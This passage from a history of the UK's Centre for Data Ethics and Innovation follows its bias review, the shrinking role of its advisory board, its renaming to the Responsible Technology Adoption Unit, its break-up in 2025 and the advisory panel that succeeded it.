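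The Centre's other main output from this period, the AI Barometer, did not depend on a ministerial reply. It used surveys and workshops with expert panels to rank the opportunities and risks of AI in several sectors. The board had expected results in 2019, but staff were still finishing the design in May 2020. Because of the pandemic, some staff had also been seconded to NHSX, the health service's digital unit, which was building a contact-tracing app. The board's May 2020 minutes mention the secondments and the Centre's COVID-19 Repository, a collection of examples of how organisations were using data and AI against the virus. They do not mention any advice on the app.

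### The bias review and the two members from Ofqual

The second major review, on bias in algorithms, covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. Sharma and Sargeant steered it, with support from Weller. The pandemic delayed the review, which was nearly ready when the exam grades made algorithms front-page news.

When the board met online on 24 September 2020 to discuss the review's final draft, two of the twelve people attending held senior posts at Ofqual. Taylor was its chair, and Stacey, who had run it before, had returned as acting chief regulator after Sally Collier resigned in August. Members discussed the review's key messages and recommendations and agreed that the board as a whole should write the preface.

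The minutes of that meeting refer to "a number of new interests" without naming the members or the interests. The board had been more open in January 2019, when the minutes recorded that Rock advised a firm the Centre had hired to run a communications workshop, and that she had played no part in hiring it. There is no record of anyone sitting out the September 2020 discussion of the bias review, which Taylor introduced.

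According to a footnote in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), Taylor "stepped away from involvement in any changes made to the final version" after the exam controversy. The footnote gives no date, so he may have withdrawn before or after the September discussion. It does not mention Stacey, who is absent from the attendance lists for November and January. Weller took part in publicity for the launch on 27 November.

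In the preface, the board referred directly to the exam results and wrote that society might reasonably want human judgment to be able to intervene when the state makes life-changing decisions. It added that choices about fairness "can only be truly legitimate if society agrees and accepts them". Taylor made much the same argument in his own paper the following year, but the board wrote the preface collectively, so there is no way to know how much of it came from him.

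The Centre had polled the public before and after the exam results and found a smaller change than the headlines suggested. The share of people who knew that organisations used algorithms to support decisions about them rose from 57% to 62%. Among those people, opposition in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm rose from 19% to 23%.

The review made 17 recommendations. It proposed that existing regulators do more, and did not call for a new regulator or Act of Parliament, at least for the time being. Its boldest proposal was a duty on public bodies to publish information about any algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. They would have to explain why they had chosen to use it, how it fitted into the decision and what they had done to make sure it treated people fairly.

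One of the review's three independent advisers thought it did not go far enough. In *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020), which the Institute for the Future of Work published on the day of the launch, the adviser blamed terms of reference centred on the word "bias", which people mostly associate with individual prejudice. The government had set the review's question in the 2018 Budget, before the board existed, so although the board had the right to approve its own work programme, it had limited control over its most important report.

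Dowden's letter of July 2021 also answered this review, about five weeks after the six-month deadline, with details in the UK government's *Appendix A* (2021). The government neither accepted nor rejected the proposed mandatory transparency duty, but said the Centre was working with the Cabinet Office's new digital office to develop and pilot transparency measures later that year. On local government, the Department for Education had asked the Centre to write guidance on using data in children's social care. In both cases the Centre was now doing some of the work it had advised the government to do.

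Other recommendations got less of a response. The Centre had asked the Home Office to define who was responsible for data analytics in policing, but the appendix does not mention this. It had also asked ministers for guidance on how the Equality Act applies to algorithms, including whether common techniques for correcting bias are lawful. The appendix refers to forthcoming guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission on the separate equality duty that applies to public bodies.

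Where the government agreed wholeheartedly, it reused the board's words. The appendix repeats two sentences from the preface nearly word for word, on the "urgent need for the world to do better" with algorithms, and presents them as the government's view. It also refers to "the challenges we identified", although the Centre had identified them.

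## Felicity Burch, two interim chairs and the end of the board

In a ministerial statement to Parliament on 10 September 2021, ten weeks after Taylor left, DCMS called the Centre's status as an expert committee "adequate" and said it was not planning a statutory footing "at this time". The statement, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces, also said that the Centre would not have to report to Parliament separately from DCMS and that MPs could scrutinise it as they would any other part of the department's work.

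Ministers based both decisions on a change in the Centre's role. After an internal review and a public consultation on the National Data Strategy, they had concluded that organisations needed more active help to use data responsibly. The Centre would now mainly be "operationalising" government policy on data and AI, which meant working with individual organisations to try out ways of governing AI. It was already doing this in areas such as local government, transport and recruitment.

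This makes some sense. In 2018 DCMS had wanted a statute for a body that would point out gaps in regulation to ministers. A team that puts ministers' policy into practice needs less protection from them, and if it works with willing partners it will rarely need a legal power to demand information. But members of the founding board had also wanted a statute to make the Centre permanent, and that reason still applied after its job changed.

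### What the new board could no longer decide

The statement also announced a new advisory board. Its terms of reference, which the Secretary of State approved, gave it a much smaller role than the founding board had.

| | Founding board, 2018–2021 | Advisory board, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Approved how the Centre divided it | Not responsible for spending |
| Work programme | Approved it, subject to the Secretary of State's agreement | Advised on priorities |
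| Publications | Accountable for the Centre's work and recommendations | No responsibility for final sign-off |
| Parliament | Annual report, through the Secretary of State | No separate report |

According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, members were meant to contribute expertise to projects, keep staff up to date with their fields, help find partners and raise the Centre's profile. They had no responsibility for its "corporate existence", a subject that had taken up a good deal of the founding board's time.

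If members had a dispute with the staff, the executive team would try to settle it. If that failed, the dispute went to a director general in DCMS, and the Secretary of State could then tell the executive team what to do. DCMS, which employed the staff, therefore had the final say. Members had to refer requests for interviews on the board's behalf to the chair and the executive team. They could speak for themselves if they made clear that their views were not necessarily the board's.

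At the first meeting, on 27 October 2021, for example, Julia Lopez, the DCMS minister for data, gave a short opening speech and left. Members then split into small groups to discuss where the Centre could be most useful. Their suggestions included projects to help the government reach its net zero target. The only action in the Centre's minutes was for staff to update and publish the board's terms of reference, after members had asked for a small change of wording.

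Advisory board members could still influence the work by persuasion. Dunn later recalled "sometimes fairly robust" feedback to staff and introductions that opened up new opportunities. But the board could no longer send a report back and insist on stronger recommendations, as the founding board had been able to do.

### Who left and who joined

Judging by the attendance list for that meeting and a later list of members, four of the founding board stayed on: Dunn, Rock, Sargeant and Weller. Floridi, Croft, Hodgson, Liautaud, Sharma, Stacey and Winston left. The board lost its professor of philosophy, its two former heads of regulators, and the bishop and the scientist whom Taylor had described as people the public would trust.

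The newcomers were more directly involved in building and using AI. Rumman Chowdhury ran Twitter's team on machine learning ethics and had founded a company that audited algorithms. Jack Clark had co-founded the AI company Anthropic and had been policy director at its rival OpenAI. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had spent three years at Amazon. Martin Hosken was a chief technologist at the software company VMware, and Mimi Zou had co-founded a firm that used AI to spot legal disputes early.

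Others came from public services and the law. Marion Oswald, a legal academic, chaired the data ethics committee that advised West Midlands Police. Eddie Copeland helped London boroughs with technology. James Plunkett was an executive director at Citizens Advice, a consumer organisation. The founding board had no member from such an organisation. Jessica Lennard also joined.

On the day DCMS announced these names, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation said that it needed to "continue to improve the overall diversity" of the board. It did not say what kind of diversity was lacking, but promised to work with DCMS on this in future recruitment. That recruitment seems never to have happened. The Centre's later membership list has eight names, all from the 2021 intake. Lennard and the four members from the founding board had left by then.

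### Burch's three programmes

Felicity Burch had been executive director for only a few weeks when DCMS made its announcement, which she welcomed in a blog post, *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK*. She was an economist by background and had worked for EEF, the manufacturers' organisation, before joining the Confederation of British Industry (CBI). According to City A.M., she led the CBI's work on consumer trust in data and the ethical use of AI, and a successful campaign for a government target on research spending.

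Hiring Burch from a business lobby group might have confirmed charities' fears about the Centre's links to industry, but it suited the new job of persuading organisations to adopt AI and showing them how to do it responsibly. Burch told Daniels in October 2023 that 19% of organisations already using data-driven technology saw uncertainty about regulation as a barrier to innovation, which fits what Taylor had argued. Taylor had also talked about the Centre's freedom to criticise, whereas Burch described a team that worked "extremely closely" with the department's policy staff to put their policies into practice.

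The Centre had three main programmes under Burch. The first, AI assurance, covered the testing, auditing and certifying of AI systems, and came closest to the standards of evidence that Taylor had called for in his farewell essay. The Centre began with a roadmap for building a market in these services, including common standards and a wider range of firms to do the checks. In December 2022 it published a study of what was helping and hindering companies. It then worked with techUK, the technology trade body, on collecting real examples of assurance. It also worked with the recruitment industry on guidance for using AI in hiring, and with the government's self-driving vehicles centre on a report about responsible innovation. This work could help companies that wanted to check their AI, but the Centre had no power to make companies do so.

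The second programme, algorithmic transparency, grew out of the transparency duty that the founding board had proposed. After asking members of the public what they would want to know, the Centre and the Cabinet Office developed the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a standard form on which public bodies could describe their algorithms. Take-up was limited at first, and in September 2023 Oswald wrote that the standard deserved to be "more widely known and adopted". By June 2026 it was compulsory for government departments, according to Tennison's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026).

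This is probably the best evidence for the ministers' 2021 decision. The government had not committed to the duty when the founding board proposed it, and officials inside government worked for years to bring in something like it. The result is narrower than the board's proposal, which would have applied to public bodies in general.

The third programme, responsible data access, was for organisations that wanted to use sensitive data but were unsure how to do so legally or safely. Its best-known project, run with the US government, was a pair of prize challenges for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let developers train AI models on sensitive data while protecting the people it describes. The payments network SWIFT and the bank BNY Mellon took part in the work.

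Dunn wanted all three programmes to do more for private companies while continuing the Centre's work with the public sector. Her other priorities were better access to good data and attention to diversity, a long-standing interest as founder of the Female Lead, which promotes women's empowerment.

### The search for a permanent chair

Dunn was supposed to serve only temporarily. According to the September 2021 statement, DCMS would continue to look for a permanent chair, and the terms of reference allowed for one with a three-year term. In October, staff told the advisory board that the search was continuing and invited members to contribute.

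DCMS seems never to have filled the role. When Dunn left in January 2023, Lawrence took over as another interim chair. Dunn (2023) wrote in her farewell post of 24 January, *Edwina Dunn*, that Lawrence would "step up to chair the Advisory Board on an interim basis" until September. The handover therefore happened around the end of January, so the April 2022 date on the membership list must be out of date.

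DCMS probably appointed Lawrence in September 2021 with the others, and he probably missed the first board meeting that October. The minutes do not include him, but they list only attendees and give no apologies for absence. Dunn called him an existing member, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) dates his membership from 2021 to 2023.

The Centre moved to DSIT during Lawrence's few months as chair. In his parting comments, he described the Centre's task as translation: officials have to fit advice from experts in different fields to political and economic reality. He thought the Centre's staff did this well. He did not comment on whether a board needed to be independent, or on the decision to close this one.

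### The board closes

The advisory board closed on 9 September 2023, one day short of two years after DCMS announced it. In its blog post of 26 September, the Centre attributed the closure to the end of the members' terms and promised to keep seeking outside advice "in an agile way".

That explains why these members left when they did, but not why the government wanted no board. Members' two-year terms could be extended by a year, and ministers could have appointed new people. The government had also gone two years without finding a permanent chair, which suggests that the board had not been a high priority for some time.

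Oswald was the only one of the four members quoted in the blog post to mention the "disbanding" of the board. She wrote that governments needed "critical friends" and that the Centre had filled that role in a way perhaps unique within government. She looked forward to its "retaining its distinct identity" and continuing to give expert advice, but it was renamed less than five months later.

### From Centre to unit

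In February 2024 the government published its response to the consultation on its AI white paper and renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from the name. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* says the new name was meant to reflect the unit's mission more accurately. The department now called the unit a "directorate", an ordinary part of the civil service.

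Ministers maintained that the remit had not changed with the name, which was reasonable, since most of the change had come in 2021. A month after the renaming, an MP asked whether the RTA would get an advisory board. Lopez (2024), the minister who had welcomed the previous advisory board to its first meeting, answered for the government in *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that it would not, because the unit was a directorate and already consulted outside experts, including former board members.

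The unit had also become smaller. The Centre counted 46 staff in 2021. By the end of March 2023 it had the equivalent of 29.9 full-time staff, according to *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, a written answer from Ian Murray (2025), a minister at DSIT. A year later the figure was about 32.9, according to another of Murray's answers. The 2021 figure may be a headcount, so the fall could be somewhat smaller than it looks. In March 2024 Lopez reported that the unit was recruiting for eight more posts, so the government was not yet winding it down.

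Burch was still in charge that June, when she was due to speak at a breakfast briefing for members of WIG, a networking organisation, about the unit's work on AI assurance. The unit ceased to exist within a few months. Her exact leaving date is unclear, and nobody seems to have succeeded her as executive director.

### The break-up, and two answers that disagree

On 22 January 2025 the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) announced on its blog that DSIT was dividing up the unit's work and staff. The RTA's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) says the department thought specialists in responsible technology would be more useful if they worked alongside the people introducing it.

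Algorithmic transparency, privacy-enhancing technologies and other work with the public sector went to the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and oversees online public services. AI assurance and the Manchester Prize, a government competition for AI projects, went to DSIT's new AI Opportunities Unit. The team that studied public attitudes joined the department's Digital Inclusion team.

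Nine months later, Murray gave Parliament two answers that are hard to reconcile. On 20 October 2025, he repeated the list above, including the work that had gone to GDS (Murray, 2025, *Innovation*). The next day, in the answer that gave the figure of 32.9 staff, he wrote that the unit was not part of GDS and that there was "no direct equivalence" between its functions and those of GDS. He added that other policy teams in DSIT had absorbed its work.

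The first answer is almost certainly right about where the work went, because it matches the unit's announcement and the statement by Kyle (2025), then Secretary of State, that "part of" the unit had joined GDS. The second makes sense only if it means that GDS had no separate team doing the old unit's job. An MP had asked how many people in GDS and the rest of DSIT were now doing equivalent work, and Murray gave no number for either. Once DSIT had mixed the unit's staff in with other teams, it could not, or at least did not, say how much of the Centre's work continued.

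Responsibility for the work passed to more senior officials with much broader jobs. Emily Middleton, an interim director general in GDS, was responsible for the public sector's adoption of AI as well as digital strategy, data and civil servants' digital skills, according to her government profile, *Interim Director General, Digital Transformation Group*. From August 2025 Ollie Ilott, the interim director general for AI, oversaw AI opportunities, which now included AI assurance, according to *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. He was also responsible for the AI Security Institute, where he had been a founding director.

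### The Responsible AI Advisory Panel

When DSIT broke up the RTA, it promised a new group of outside advisers, the Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The panel first met more than a year later, on 2 March 2026. Its chair is Jeni Tennison, a former head of the Open Data Institute who now runs the campaign group Connected by Data.

The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists fourteen other members. They include representatives of the Trades Union Congress and the Local Government Association, the founder of the parents' website Mumsnet, and the head of responsible AI at Lloyds Banking Group. Neil Lawrence is the only one who also sat on the Centre's board.

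The terms of reference in the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025) describe an "informal stakeholder group" with an initial term of one year, reporting to a junior DSIT minister. Its fourteen members are unpaid and are each expected to give one or two hours a month, or 14 to 28 hours in total. The Centre could ask for roughly that much from a single member of its advisory board, who was paid for up to three days a month.

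In some respects the panel has more freedom than that board had. It draws up its own work programme, though it must discuss it with the minister, and it can examine individual government AI projects in detail. It has started with Gov Voice, a reusable AI service for government departments, and AI tutoring tools for schools. One early lesson was that public bodies find it hard to test chatbots because many lack a set of correctly answered questions to compare the output with.

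In June 2026 Tennison described the panel as a pilot, and wrote that it was "not a governance body" and could not give assurance that public bodies were using AI responsibly. The panel plans to publish an independent report at the end of its first term.

### After DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and in his first week abolished DSIT, the department to which the panel reported. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out where DSIT's responsibilities went, but not in enough detail to trace every part of the Centre's old work.

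| Work | From January 2025 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic transparency, privacy-enhancing technologies and responsible AI in public services | GDS | GDS moved to DCMS, but the Cabinet Office took over public sector AI adoption |
| AI assurance | AI Opportunities Unit | Probably the business department |
| Public attitudes | Digital Inclusion team | Probably DCMS |

The entry for AI assurance relies on Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026), which reported that the business department would oversee AI adoption and preparedness. The entry for public attitudes assumes that the team stayed with digital inclusion, which went to DCMS according to the Institute of Directors' *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here*.

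Ministers justified this much as DSIT had justified breaking up the RTA, by arguing that technology was part of everything government did, so expertise in it belonged in every department. Ball worried that they had spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to manage it.

The advisory panel is an example of how this could happen. It belongs to GDS, which is now in DCMS, but it advises on the use of AI across government. The Cabinet Office now leads that work, with a new *AI to power change at the heart of government* taskforce under Lord Vallance. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet does not mention the panel. If the panel has moved with GDS, Lawrence is again advising DCMS, which appointed him in 2021.
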